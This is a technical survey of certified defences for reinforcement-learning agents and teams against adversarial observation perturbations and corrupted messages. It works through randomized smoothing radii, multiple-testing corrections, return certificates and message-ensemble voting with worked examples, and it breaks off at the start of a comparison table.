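Attack experiments test a team only against the attacks that someone ran, and a more harmful one may exist. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) shows how misleading such tests can be for single agents on three Atari games. As a defence, the agents added random noise to each observation before choosing an action. A standard gradient attack reduced their reward by 23.6% on average, while an attack with the same budget that accounted for the noise reduced it by 61.8%. On the game Freeway, the score fell from 34 to 32 under the first attack and to 6.6 under the second.

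An action certificate gives a radius around an observation and proves that no perturbation within it changes the agent's action. The proof does not rely on searching for attacks, so it covers every attack within that radius, including those that nobody has invented yet. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes certification as a way to end the repeated contest between attackers and defenders.

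Exact certification methods determine whether a harmful perturbation exists. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that none had scaled beyond moderate-sized networks. Conservative methods scale better, but they may fail to certify an action that is safe. Randomized smoothing is conservative and works with a network of any size.

### A vote over noisy copies

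An agent with a smoothed policy makes many copies of its observation, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and runs its ordinary policy $\pi$ on all of them. It then takes the action that wins the most votes:

$$\tilde\pi(o) = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{P}\big(\pi(o + \eta) = a\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I) .$$

The noise masks small perturbations. With 96 features and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1, the noise has a typical $\ell_2$ length of 0.98. A perturbation of length 0.05 barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so the votes cannot change much.

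Suppose a Stalker attacks the left Zealot in 90% of the copies and the right one in the other 10%. An adversary needs to push the left Zealot's share below half. A given perturbation lowers that share most if the policy switches targets along a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation, because it then moves as many copies as possible across the boundary.

In this worst case, only one dimension matters. The boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the true observation, since 90% of a normal distribution lies below that value. A perturbation of length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ moves the centre of the cloud $\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma$ standard deviations towards the boundary. The top action's share of the votes, $p_A$, therefore cannot fall below

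$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

| Length of the perturbation | Lowest possible share for the left Zealot |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 78% |
| 0.10 | 61% |
| 0.128 | 50% |
| 0.15 | 41% |

With more than two actions, let $p_A$ be a lower limit on the top action's share and $p_B$ an upper limit on the share of any other action. Cohen and colleagues prove that the top action stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

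$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big) .$$

For the Stalker, $R = 0.05 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.128$.

The theorem assumes nothing about the network, not even a Lipschitz constant, because smoothing provides one. If each action's score is $\Phi^{-1}$ of its vote share, no score can change by more than $1/\sigma$ times the change in the observation. With $L = 1/\sigma$, the earlier rule that no perturbation smaller than the action gap divided by $2L$ can change the action gives the same radius as the theorem.

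The radius is also the largest that can be proved from the vote shares alone. In the earlier linear example, with a gap of 0.2 and 96 weights of size 0.05, the shortest perturbation that changes the action has length $0.2/(0.05\sqrt{96}) \approx 0.41$. If the vote shares were known exactly, the certified radius would equal this length. A perturbation of this length spread evenly over the features changes each one by 0.042, the same threshold as before.

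### How large the radius can be

More noise allows a larger radius but also hides useful information. In Cohen and colleagues' image classifiers, accuracy on undisturbed pictures fell from 67% to 44% when $\sigma$ rose from 0.25 to 1.

The number of votes also limits the radius, because the agent has to estimate the vote shares from a sample. Even if all 10,000 copies choose the same action, the agent can conclude with 99% confidence only that the action's true share is at least $0.01^{1/10{,}000}$, or 99.954%. That gives a radius of $3.31\sigma$, which is 0.33 when $\sigma$ is 0.1. Ten times as many votes would raise the radius only to 0.39.

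These radii are small compared with the attacks in the StarCraft experiments, where a budget of 0.1 per feature allows a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.98. Certifying a radius that large with 10,000 votes would require $\sigma$ to be at least 0.30, even if every vote agreed, and noise of that size would move a typical health reading by almost a third of the full bar. The Stalker's radius of 0.128 covers changes of only 0.013 per feature if all 96 features change at once.

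### From one agent to four

*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022; published at AAAI 2023) was the first work to certify teams in this way. Its simplest method treats the team as one large agent. It adds noise to every agent's observations, records the resulting joint actions, and certifies the most frequent one.

The radius then shrinks as the team grows. The noise is independent for each agent and each agent acts on its own observation, so the probability that all of them keep their actions is the product of their individual probabilities. If four agents each keep their action in 90% of the copies, all four do so in $0.9^4 = 65.6\%$. Cohen and colleagues' procedure treats all the remaining votes as votes for the runner-up, so $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the radius falls to about 0.040. Estimating the share of the second most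 common joint action separately, as Mu and colleagues do, gives a larger radius. The table assumes that each agent has one alternative action, which it chooses in the other 10% of the copies.

| Agents | Share of the top joint action | Radius with $p_B = 1 - p_A$ | Radius with the runner-up's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 81% | 0.088 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 66% | 0.040 | 0.093 |
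| 7 | 48% | None | 0.078 |

The remedy is to count each agent's votes separately. Agent $n$ gets its own radius $d_n$ from the same formula, and the team's radius is the smallest of them:

$$D = \min\{d_1, d_2, \ldots, d_N\} .$$

In the example, all four radii are 0.128, so $D$ is 0.128 too. The team takes the same joint action in both versions, because when agents choose independently, the most likely joint action combines each agent's most likely action.

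The two versions also cover different perturbations. The joint radius limits the length of the perturbation to all four agents' observations, joined into one vector. A radius of 0.040 allows a perturbation of 0.040 to one agent alone, or 0.020 to each of the four. The separate radii allow 0.128 to every agent at once, which is a joint length of 0.256. Mu and colleagues describe the joint version's bound as if it applied to each agent, but the theorem doesn't support that when several agents are perturbed at once.

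Separate certification covers more than joint certification because it uses the fact that an error in one agent's observation cannot directly change another agent's action. This would no longer be true if the agents exchanged messages based on their observations.

Using the smallest radius for the whole team discards information about the other agents. If the four agents' radii were 0.20, 0.15, 0.13 and 0.02, the team's radius would be 0.02, although three of the agents could tolerate much larger errors. The full list would show an operator which agent's sensor most needs protection.

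### How the risk of a false certificate adds up

Each certificate can be wrong because it is based on a random sample of votes. If each has a 1% chance of error, the chance that at least one of $N$ certificates is wrong is at most $N$ times 1%, a limit called the union bound. For four agents at one step, the bound is 4%. Over a 25-step episode, the four agents need 100 certificates and the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. If the errors were independent and each had exactly a 1% chance, at least one would occur in about 63% of these episodes.

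The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted error among the tests. Keeping the total at 1% would leave 0.01% for each of the 100 tests. Mu and colleagues consider this kind of correction too conservative because it can reject many true certificates.

With 10,000 votes, however, the correction has very little effect. An agent whose top action wins 90% of the votes gets a radius of about 0.124 at an error level of 1% and 0.122 at 0.01%. To show that an action's true share is above half, the agent needs 51.2% of the votes at the 1% level and 51.9% at the 0.01% level. The correction would matter more with only 100 votes, where the number needed would rise from 63 to 69.

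### Passing more agents with Benjamini-Hochberg

Mu and colleagues use a less strict correction. At each step, they run a binomial test for each agent of whether its most common action has a true share of at least half. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the true share were only half. A small p-value is evidence that supports certifying the agent.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all $H$ tests from smallest to largest. It finds the largest rank $k$ at which the p-value is at most $k\alpha/H$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen error level, and passes every test up to that rank. With four agents, one test per agent and a level of 0.05, the thresholds for ranks 1 to 4 are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05.

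| Rank | P-value | Bonferroni limit | Passes | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.0250 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.0125 | No | 0.0375 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.0125 | No | 0.0500 | No |

Benjamini-Hochberg passes three agents and Bonferroni passes two, but they limit different error rates. As *E-values as unnormalized weights in multiple testing* (2022) explains, Bonferroni limits the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of even one false pass. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of passes that are false.

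A certificate for the whole team needs a limit on the chance of any false pass, because a single one makes the certificate wrong. Suppose two of four agents clearly pass, while the other two have top actions with a true share of only half. At a level of 0.05, the chance that at least one of those two passes is about 7.4% under Benjamini-Hochberg and 2.5% under Bonferroni.

The test only checks whether an action's share is above half, while the certified radius depends on how far above half it is. Each radius uses a lower limit on the share that has its own chance of being wrong, and the Benjamini-Hochberg correction doesn't account for that. Mu and colleagues mention dividing the error level by the number of agents, and doing this for the lower limits would correct for these errors at a single time step. Their procedure starts afresh at every time step, so a claim about a whole episode would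 need a further correction.

### Weighting agents by importance

Before they apply Benjamini-Hochberg, Mu and colleagues multiply each p-value by an importance factor. It compares the team's score for the current joint action with an average over what agent $n$ might have done instead:

$$IF^n(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \mathbb{P}\big(\tilde\pi^n(s) = a'\big)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{a}^{-n}, a')\big) .$$

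Here $\mathbf{a}^{-n}$ denotes the other agents' actions. Suppose the team's score is 10 if a Stalker attacks the left Zealot and 7 if it attacks the right one, and the Stalker attacks the left one in 90% of the noisy copies. The average score is 9.7, so the Stalker's importance factor is 10 − 9.7 = 0.3.

Giving some tests priority over others is a standard technique. The weighted Benjamini-Hochberg procedure divides each p-value by a weight, so a test with a larger weight passes more easily. Normally, the analyst must fix the weights without looking at the data behind the p-values, and the weights must average 1, so that making one test easier makes another harder. *E-values as unnormalized weights in multiple testing* compares the requirement that weights average 1 to a fixed budget that the tests share.

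Multiplying by an importance factor is the same as dividing by a weight of $1/IF^n$, and these weights meet neither condition. Their average depends on the units of the reward. The table shows the results of applying three sets of equal importance factors to the same p-values, again at a level of 0.05.

| Importance factor of every agent | Corrected p-values | Agents that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001, 0.0012, 0.003, 0.02 | 4 |
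| 1 | 0.001, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.005, 0.06, 0.15, 1 | 1 |

All three rows could describe the same team with its rewards measured in different units. The team would behave identically in each case, but the number of certified agents would range from one to four.

*Asymptotic and compound e-values* (2024) gives the error rate that a weighted procedure guarantees. For $K$ tests with fixed weights $w_k$, and p-values that are independent or positively related in a suitable way, the false discovery rate is at most

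$$\frac{\alpha}{K} \sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}} w_k ,$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of tests that should fail. If the weights add up to $K$, this is never more than $\alpha$. Four importance factors of 0.1 give four weights of 10, and the limit rises to 50% if no agent deserves to pass. This is a real loss of protection, because multiplying every p-value by 0.1 has the same effect as raising the level from 0.05 to 0.5.

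An importance factor is zero if the agent's choice makes no difference to the team's score, and the agent then passes however weak the evidence is. The factor can also be negative, if an alternative action has a higher score than the current one. If all the factors were fixed in advance and at least 1, the weights would be at most 1, and the procedure's only fault would be that it is stricter than necessary.

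The factors also depend on the same votes as the p-values, so an agent that nearly always chooses the same action has both a small p-value and a factor near zero.

One known exception is that weights don't have to average 1 if they are e-values independent of the p-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the test should fail. The definition of the importance factor doesn't guarantee that the expected value of $1/IF^n$ is at most 1, and $1/IF^n$ isn't independent of the p-values, so the correction has no general error guarantee.

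A valid version could estimate importance from separate simulations, turn the estimates into positive weights and rescale them to average 1. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) notes that weighted p-values are no longer ordinary p-values, but that Benjamini-Hochberg still works with fixed weights like these when the tests are independent. A weighted Bonferroni correction would limit the chance of even one false pass, however the tests depend on each other.

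#### Agents that drop out

The calculation of the smallest radius excludes any agent that fails the corrected test. Suppose four agents would have radii of 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.01. If all of them pass, the team's radius is 0.01. If the fourth fails, the reported radius rises to 0.10, although the team is no safer.

The procedure also returns the list of agents that passed, and its theorem covers only those agents. A reported radius therefore certifies the joint action only if every agent is on the list.

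Mu and colleagues intend the correction to exclude agents that have little effect on the team. Multiplying by the importance factor does the opposite, because a small factor makes an agent more likely to pass the test and count towards the smallest radius. An important agent is more likely to fail and be excluded, so the reported radius could leave out the agent whose errors would do the most harm.

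### Results at each step

Mu and colleagues applied the method to teams trained with VDN and QMIX in two games, Checkers with two agents and Switch with four. They used 10,000 noisy copies per decision and an error level of 1%.

In Checkers, the two QMIX agents had similar radii at each step when $\sigma$ was 0.03, and the second agent's were slightly larger when $\sigma$ was 0.1. With VDN, the second agent's radius was always much larger than the first's. Mu and colleagues suggest that VDN lets one agent learn only a simpler strategy once the other has learned a useful one, whereas QMIX encourages both to learn. A simple strategy that depends little on the observation would have a large radius, but they did not test this explanation.

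At some steps in Switch, the reported team radius was not the smallest of the four agents' radii, because some agents had dropped out. Those steps have no certificate for the full joint action.

Radii at different noise levels are also hard to compare, because the radius grows in proportion to $\sigma$ if the vote shares stay the same. A larger radius at $\sigma = 0.1$ than at $\sigma = 0.03$ therefore doesn't mean that the underlying network is more robust. The two settings produce different smoothed teams, which may not perform the task equally well.

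### What the guarantee covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed team, in which every agent acts on the outcome of a vote. It does not cover the same networks when they act once on each raw observation, as they normally do. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* makes this distinction. Its robots run without the vote, and the paper uses the certified radius only to check how smooth its policy is.

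Acting by vote can also lower performance. In single-agent experiments, Sun and colleagues found that earlier smoothed agents earned much less reward than ordinary ones even without an attack, and were hardly more robust. Training with the noise improved both reward and robustness. For agents with discrete actions, they also placed a second network in front of the policy to remove some of the noise.

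The vote takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 copies per decision, four agents need a million network evaluations instead of 100 for a 25-step episode.

Cohen and colleagues use far fewer noisy copies to make a prediction than to certify it. Their image classifier took 0.15 seconds to predict with 100 copies and 110 seconds to certify with about 100,000. With 100 copies, it returned no answer 12% of the time, but a policy controlling a Stalker in battle must always return an action.

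Counting fewer votes in this way weakens the protection near the edge of the certified radius. In the Stalker example, a perturbation of 0.12 is within the radius of 0.128, but it can reduce the top action's share to 53%. An agent that counted only 100 votes would then choose the other action about a quarter of the time.

An agent can compute a certified radius around the observation it receives, even if that observation has been perturbed. If the true observation lies within that radius, the smoothed policy would choose the same action there. But the agent can't tell how large the perturbation was, and a large enough one could produce an observation where the wrong action has a wide radius.

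A certificate for one step also covers only the current observation. If an agent has a recurrent memory, earlier false readings may already have changed its hidden state, and the vote uses that state without accounting for the change.

An action certificate also does not guarantee anything about the team's return. A Stalker that always attacks left has an unlimited radius, however bad that choice is. Conversely, an agent may change its action without reducing the team's reward. If every agent's perturbation stayed within a valid radius at every step, the smoothed team would act as it does without a disturbance and get the same expected return. This no longer follows if even one action is uncertified, because the team may then reach states that no certificate covers. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) certifies a single agent's total reward directly, and Mu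 and colleagues use a tree search to look for a lower bound on a team's reward.

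## Certificates for the team's return and for corrupted messages

A smoothed team keeps its expected return if every action is certified at every step, but the return can stay good even if some actions change. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of Pong, where the agent's moves matter far more when the ball is approaching its paddle than when the ball is flying away. A return certificate allows some actions to change and proves a lower bound on the return.

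### Following the uncertified actions

Mu and colleagues obtain such a value by simulating the possible outcomes wherever an action is uncertified. At each step, each agent's policy chooses an action for every noisy copy of the agent's observation, and the importance-weighted test checks whether the most common action has a clear majority. If it does, the algorithm follows only that action. Otherwise it also follows the second most common action, so the episode splits into two branches. The certified return is the lowest return of all the branches.

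Suppose one Stalker's vote is close at step 3 of a battle and again at step 8. The algorithm then simulates four battles. If their returns are 20, 18, 17 and 12, the certified return is 12.

The certified radius is the smallest one at any step of any branch. For each agent, the algorithm computes

$$d = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p) ,$$

where $p$ is a lower limit on a share of the votes. If the algorithm follows one action, this is the top action's share. If it follows two, it is their combined share.

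The guarantee can fail when the radius is computed from the combined share. Suppose a Stalker's votes split 40% for attacking left, 35% for attacking right and 25% for retreating. The two attacks have a combined share of 75%, which gives a radius of $0.67\sigma$. A perturbation of that size can raise the share for retreating to 50% while the two attacks divide the rest. The Stalker then retreats, which the search never simulated. Even a perturbation of about $0.3\sigma$ can be enough. For the guarantee to hold, the search would have to follow every action that could win the vote, or report a smaller radius.

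The method also needs a simulator that can return to a stored state and try a different joint action from there. It simulates each joint action only once, so it assumes that the same joint action in the same state always has the same result. If shots could randomly miss, a single simulation might fail to show a much worse possible outcome.

Four agents make 100 decisions in a 25-step episode. If 10 of those decisions are uncertified, there can be 1,024 branches, and if 20 are, there can be about a million. Each step of each branch needs its own vote, so even 1,024 branches could need about a billion network evaluations.

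Mu and colleagues reduce this work by pruning. If the lowest return found so far is 12 and another branch has already collected 13 points, the algorithm abandons that branch. This is valid only if rewards are never negative, because a later penalty could otherwise bring the branch below 12. (The printed algorithm adds the team's score $Q$ at each step instead of the reward. This is presumably a slip, since $Q$ already includes future rewards.)

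### Certified returns for two and four agents

Mu and colleagues compared each certified return with the return under projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes several gradient steps. The worst-case return is at least the certified return and at most the return under PGD. Where the table lists three values, they are for smoothing noise $\sigma$ of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.1.

| Team | Certified radius, in $\ell_2$ | Certified return | Return under attack |
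|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, Checkers, 2 agents | 0.012, 0.022, 0.031 | 79.84 throughout | 79.84 throughout |
| QMIX, Checkers, 2 agents | 0.014, 0.037, 0.038 | 19.96 throughout | 19.96 throughout |
| VDN, Switch, 4 agents | 0.015, 0.284, 0.036 | 19.4, 14.4, 14.0 | 19.4, 19.4, 14.4 |
| QMIX, Switch, 4 agents | 0.017, 0.023, 0.038 | −20 throughout | −20 throughout |

The radius of 0.284 is almost certainly a misprint for 0.0284. With 10,000 copies, no certified radius can exceed $3.31\sigma$, which is 0.199 when $\sigma$ is 0.06. A radius of 0.284 would require about four million copies in complete agreement. The corrected value also falls between the radii at the other two noise levels.

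With that correction, all the radii lie between $0.31\sigma$ and $0.62\sigma$, corresponding to a vote share of 62% to 73% at the least secure decision. The radius is sound at that decision if a single action had that share, but if it was the combined share of two actions, a third action might win the vote within the stated radius.

In Checkers, the certified return equals the return under attack, so no valid certificate could be higher. In Switch, the VDN team's certified return fell from 19.4 to 14.4 when $\sigma$ rose from 0.03 to 0.06, but its return under attack was still 19.4. The worst-case return at $\sigma = 0.06$ could be anywhere between 14.4 and 19.4.

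A certified minimum return can also be too low to be of much use. The QMIX team's return on Switch was certified not to fall below −20, and it was −20 under attack at every noise level, while the VDN team was certified at 14 or more. The QMIX team had probably not learned the task. It was also the only team for which Mu and colleagues had to simulate every branch to the end, because its rewards were negative.

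They conclude that VDN gets a higher return than QMIX but is less robust. The radii support the claim about robustness in five of the six comparisons. The exception is Switch at $\sigma = 0.06$, where VDN has the larger radius with or without the misprint. The differences in radius are also small compared with the differences in return. In Checkers, QMIX's radii are slightly larger, but they apply to a return that is a quarter of VDN's.

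On the single-agent game Freeway, Mu and colleagues' method certified higher returns than CROP, an earlier method that also uses a tree search. CROP averages each action's score over noisy copies and bounds how fast that average can change. Mu and colleagues count how many noisy copies choose each action and leave out actions that none chose, so their tree contains fewer bad branches. They also report experiments with teams of four and ten agents in a traffic game.

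### Certifying a whole episode at once

Policy smoothing, the method in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, needs neither a vote nor a tree. A single agent adds Gaussian noise to each new observation and acts once on the result. The adversary has one budget $B$ for the whole episode:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert \delta_t \rVert_2^2} \le B .$$

It can spread this budget evenly or save it for the most important moments, such as when the ball is near the paddle. It can also base each perturbation on everything that has happened so far.

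The usual smoothing proof fails under this adaptation because it compares two distributions of noisy observations that differ only in their centres. Over an episode, the noise at one step affects the agent's action, and therefore what the adversary sees before it chooses the next perturbation. Later perturbations can then depend on earlier noise, so the two distributions no longer have the same shape.

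The new proof starts by showing that an adversary gains nothing from making random choices. It then shows that no adaptive adversary can push the probability of a good result below a limit, which is the worst that an adversary could do by spending its whole budget on a single number in the first observation. If the undisturbed agent earns at least some return $c$ with probability $p$, then under any attack within the budget

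$$\mathbb{P}(\text{return} \ge c) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right) .$$

This is the same formula that limits how far a perturbation can reduce an action's share of the votes, applied here to the outcome of a whole episode.

Suppose an agent always earns at least 10 points and earns 20 in 90% of episodes. Its average is 19. The bound on the probability of earning 20 gives a bound on the average:

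| Total perturbation $B$ | Lowest chance of earning 20 | Lowest average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 19.0 |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 78% | 17.8 |
| $\sigma$ | 61% | 16.1 |
| $2\sigma$ | 24% | 12.4 |

The probabilities are estimated by playing many episodes in which the noise is the only disturbance. The experiments used 10,000 episodes, enough to estimate the probabilities of reaching every possible return to within about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The method also works for continuous actions because it doesn't require the action to stay the same.

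On Cartpole and a one-round version of Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average return was higher than the return an ordinary agent earned under attack. An attack on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the certificate allows. The attack may have been weak, or these agents may have been safer than the bound shows. In general the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because some environment and policy reach it exactly.

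The certificates did not scale with the length of the game when the agent played a full match of Pong. If sensors are wrong by a similar amount at every step, the total $\ell_2$ perturbation grows with the square root of the number of steps. A certificate for a match 20 times as long must therefore cover a total perturbation about 4.5 times as large, but the noise that the agent can tolerate does not grow in the same way.

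### Training for a better guarantee

Policy smoothing gives a useful guarantee only if the agent performs well under the noise that smoothing adds. Agents are usually trained with this noise, but their certified return can still drop quickly as the budget grows. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) train agents specifically to raise the certified return.

Their method, CAMP, adds a penalty whenever the gap between the two best action scores on a noisy observation is smaller than a target $\eta$:

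$$\lambda \max\{0,\; \eta - [Q(o+\varepsilon, a_1) - Q(o+\varepsilon, a_2)]\} .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the smoothing noise and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A wider gap makes the noise less likely to change the action. Widening the gap would do harm if the network had ranked the actions wrongly, so CAMP applies the penalty only where a second (reference) network agrees that $a_1$ is better than $a_2$.

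The reference network learns ordinary scores from the rewards. The main network learns to favor the same actions while widening the gaps between their scores. Wang and colleagues separated the two networks because adding the penalty directly to ordinary Q-learning made the scores too high and the training unstable. The separation also makes it harder for the main network to satisfy the penalty by multiplying all its scores, since that would change how strongly it favors each action. Wang and colleagues report certified returns up to twice those of earlier methods. CAMP changes how the agent trains, but the certificate still comes from the policy-smoothing theorem.

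An average return can hide occasional disasters. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) certifies a measure that penalises them, the exponential utility

$$U = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta \,\cdot\, \text{return}}\big], \qquad \beta < 0 .$$

An agent that always earns 10 has a utility of 10. One that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability earns the same on average, but its utility is 3.4 when $\beta$ is −0.2.

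The method bounds this utility by finding its worst case over all distributions of episodes close enough to the undisturbed one, including some that no real perturbation could produce. Including these extra distributions makes the search a convex optimisation problem, which a standard solver can handle using sampled episodes.

The derivation assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. For budgets in $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$, the policy-smoothing theorem can justify this simplification, because it shows that later, adaptive perturbations with the same total $\ell_2$ size cannot do more damage. The paper states its result for every $\ell_p$ norm with finite $p \ge 1$, but the justification fails when $p$ is greater than 2, because spreading a perturbation over many steps gives it a larger $\ell_2$ size within the same budget. The experiments used only $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$.

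They found that agents trained to be moderately risk-averse generally had better certificates, even when the certificate measured the plain average. In the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander, the certified values rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

A machine-repair task suggests why. The agent repairs a machine once its wear reaches a threshold. Each repair costs 2, and letting the machine fail costs 5. A risk-averse agent repairs earlier, so a badly worn machine is well past its threshold and a small error in the wear reading is less likely to prevent the repair. An agent that is too cautious pays for unnecessary repairs.

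The Lunar Lander results cover budgets of up to 1, but the smoothing noise has a standard deviation of only 0.05. At a budget of 1, which is 20 standard deviations, smoothing can guarantee hardly more than the agent's lowest possible return, so the comparisons at small budgets are more informative.

### What a team would need

The experiments with policy smoothing, CAMP and the risk-sensitive certificate all used single agents. But the policy-smoothing theorem allows partial observations and does not require a Markov process, so it could also apply to a whole team with separate policies, memories and messages, as long as every agent adds noise to each new observation before using it. The theorem still applies when agents exchange messages, because they compute the messages from the noisy observations.

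The budget is the main obstacle. It has to cover the perturbations to all the agents at all steps. If an attack changes each of $n$ agents' observations by $d$ in $\ell_2$ at each of $T$ steps, its total size is

$$B = d\sqrt{nT} .$$

For five agents and 100 steps, $B$ is about 22 times $d$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a budget of one standard deviation, the certificate would cover errors of only 0.0045 per agent per step, or 0.01 if the attack perturbs one agent throughout. At the same noise level, Mu and colleagues' tree search covered errors of 0.031 to 0.038 for every agent at every step. Tree search is therefore better suited to persistent sensor errors, and policy smoothing to a brief attack that concentrates its budget on a few important moments.

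A team's ability to compensate would affect the certificate only by raising $p$, because a team whose members cover for each other should earn a good return more often under noise. The bound still covers the worst case for how a perturbation turns good episodes into bad ones. Unlike separate action certificates, it does not use the fact that an error in one agent's observation cannot directly change a teammate's action. A stronger return certificate for teams would have to use this fact.

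An extension of CAMP to VDN or QMIX could widen the gaps in each agent's own scores, but this could also make coordination harder. Two Stalkers with equally good targets need to agree on one, and training each to prefer its current choice more strongly could make them stick to different targets. The penalty would have to reward confidence in a joint action instead.

### Voting over messages

All the certificates so far limit the size of a perturbation, but a false message can be completely different from the true one. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) allows any change to a message but limits how many messages an attacker can alter.

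In a team of $N$ agents that all send messages to one another, each agent receives $N-1$ messages. During training, the agent acts on its own history and a random subset of $k$ messages. After training, it runs the same policy on every subset of $k$ messages and takes the action the policy outputs most often. This method is called a message ensemble.

With ten agents and $k = 2$, each agent receives nine messages, which form 36 pairs. If two of the messages are corrupted, 15 pairs contain at least one of them and 21 are clean. An action with at least 16 votes must therefore have the support of at least one clean pair. For $C$ corrupted messages, the general condition is

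$$\text{votes for the winner} > \binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k} .$$

| Corrupted messages | Clean pairs | Corrupted pairs | Votes needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 21 | 15 | 16 |
| 3 | 15 | 21 | 22 |
| 4 | 10 | 26 | 27 |

The agent can check this condition at every step for an assumed number of corrupted messages, without knowing which messages are corrupted. With three corrupted messages, the 21 pairs that include a corrupted message can outvote the clean pairs even if the clean pairs all agree. Voting with single messages instead of pairs would tolerate up to four corrupted messages out of nine, but each vote would use less information. The defence therefore works whenever fewer than half of the messages are corrupted only if $k$ is small enough.

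Small teams have little choice in how many messages each vote uses. In a team of five, each agent receives four messages and can tolerate one corrupted message, but clean subsets outnumber corrupted ones only if each vote uses a single message. A team of three cannot tolerate any corrupted messages, because one would be half of the two that each agent receives.

#### What the vote guarantees

The certificate proves that some set of clean messages supports the agent's action, but not that the action stays the same or that most clean messages support it. Suppose the 21 pairs of clean messages produce ten votes for attacking left, ten for attacking right and one for retreating. Two corrupted messages could add 15 votes for retreating, which would then win with 16. The certificate would still hold, although 20 of the 21 clean pairs voted for an attack.

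Sun and colleagues use this to derive a guarantee on the return. If the voting condition holds at every step and clean subsets outnumber corrupted ones, the return under attack is at least the lowest return the same policy could get by acting on random clean subsets. This is because any sequence of actions the attacker can cause could also have occurred with an unlucky choice of clean messages.

The lowest possible return can be far below the average, and it is hard to measure. Sun and colleagues suggest estimating it by running the policy during training. But if only one of 36 pairs leads to a bad action, random choices would select that pair 20 steps in a row with a probability of about $10^{-31}$. Even thousands of training runs would probably miss that sequence, but an attacker who can swing the vote at every step could cause it. The lowest return seen in training would therefore not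 be a proven lower bound.

For continuous actions, the agent takes the median of the suggested values in each dimension. If clean subsets outnumber corrupted ones, each median lies between two clean suggestions. This is reassuring when the suggestions are speeds of 40 and 50 miles per hour, but less so when some subsets suggest steering left around an obstacle and others suggest steering right, because the median could steer the car straight at the obstacle.

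The return guarantee for continuous actions depends on how much the actions within that range can differ in their effects:

$$\text{permitted loss} = \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma} .$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference in immediate reward, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible discounted return, and $\epsilon_P$ measures the largest difference in the probabilities of the next state. With a discount of 0.99 and a largest return of 100, an $\epsilon_P$ of 0.01 permits a loss of 99, so the guarantee is informative only when the clean suggestions have almost the same effects.

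#### Tests, and errors outside the messages

Sun and colleagues tested the ensemble on two tasks, one with nine agents collecting food and one with ten agents managing stocks of three products for 300 buyers. They used pairs of messages, which protects against up to two corrupted messages in both tasks. With one or two corrupted, the reward stayed close to its normal level. With three, where the guarantee no longer applies, the ensemble still did better than ordinary training and adversarial training. Under strong attacks, agents without this defence sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages.

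The ensemble also worked fairly well in the food task when it used a single random pair of messages instead of voting over all 28 pairs. If two of the eight messages are corrupted, a random pair contains neither of them 54% of the time. Sampling more subsets takes more computation but gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

The certificate does not protect an agent from errors in its own observations, since every vote uses the same history. For the same reason, that history must not include received messages. If a recurrent network stored a false message, the error would affect every later vote, including votes from subsets with no false messages.

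The guarantee can cover a teammate's faulty sensor. If the sensor produces one false message, each receiver can outvote that message, but the teammate's own action is not protected. If fog affects the sensors of more than half the team, most messages may be wrong and the guarantee fails. The return theorem protects only one receiver and treats the other agents' policies as fixed. If every agent used the ensemble and met the voting condition at every step, the same argument would apply to the team's joint actions.

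### How the guarantees compare

| Method | What it protects | Permitted disturbance | Main assumptions | Largest team tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
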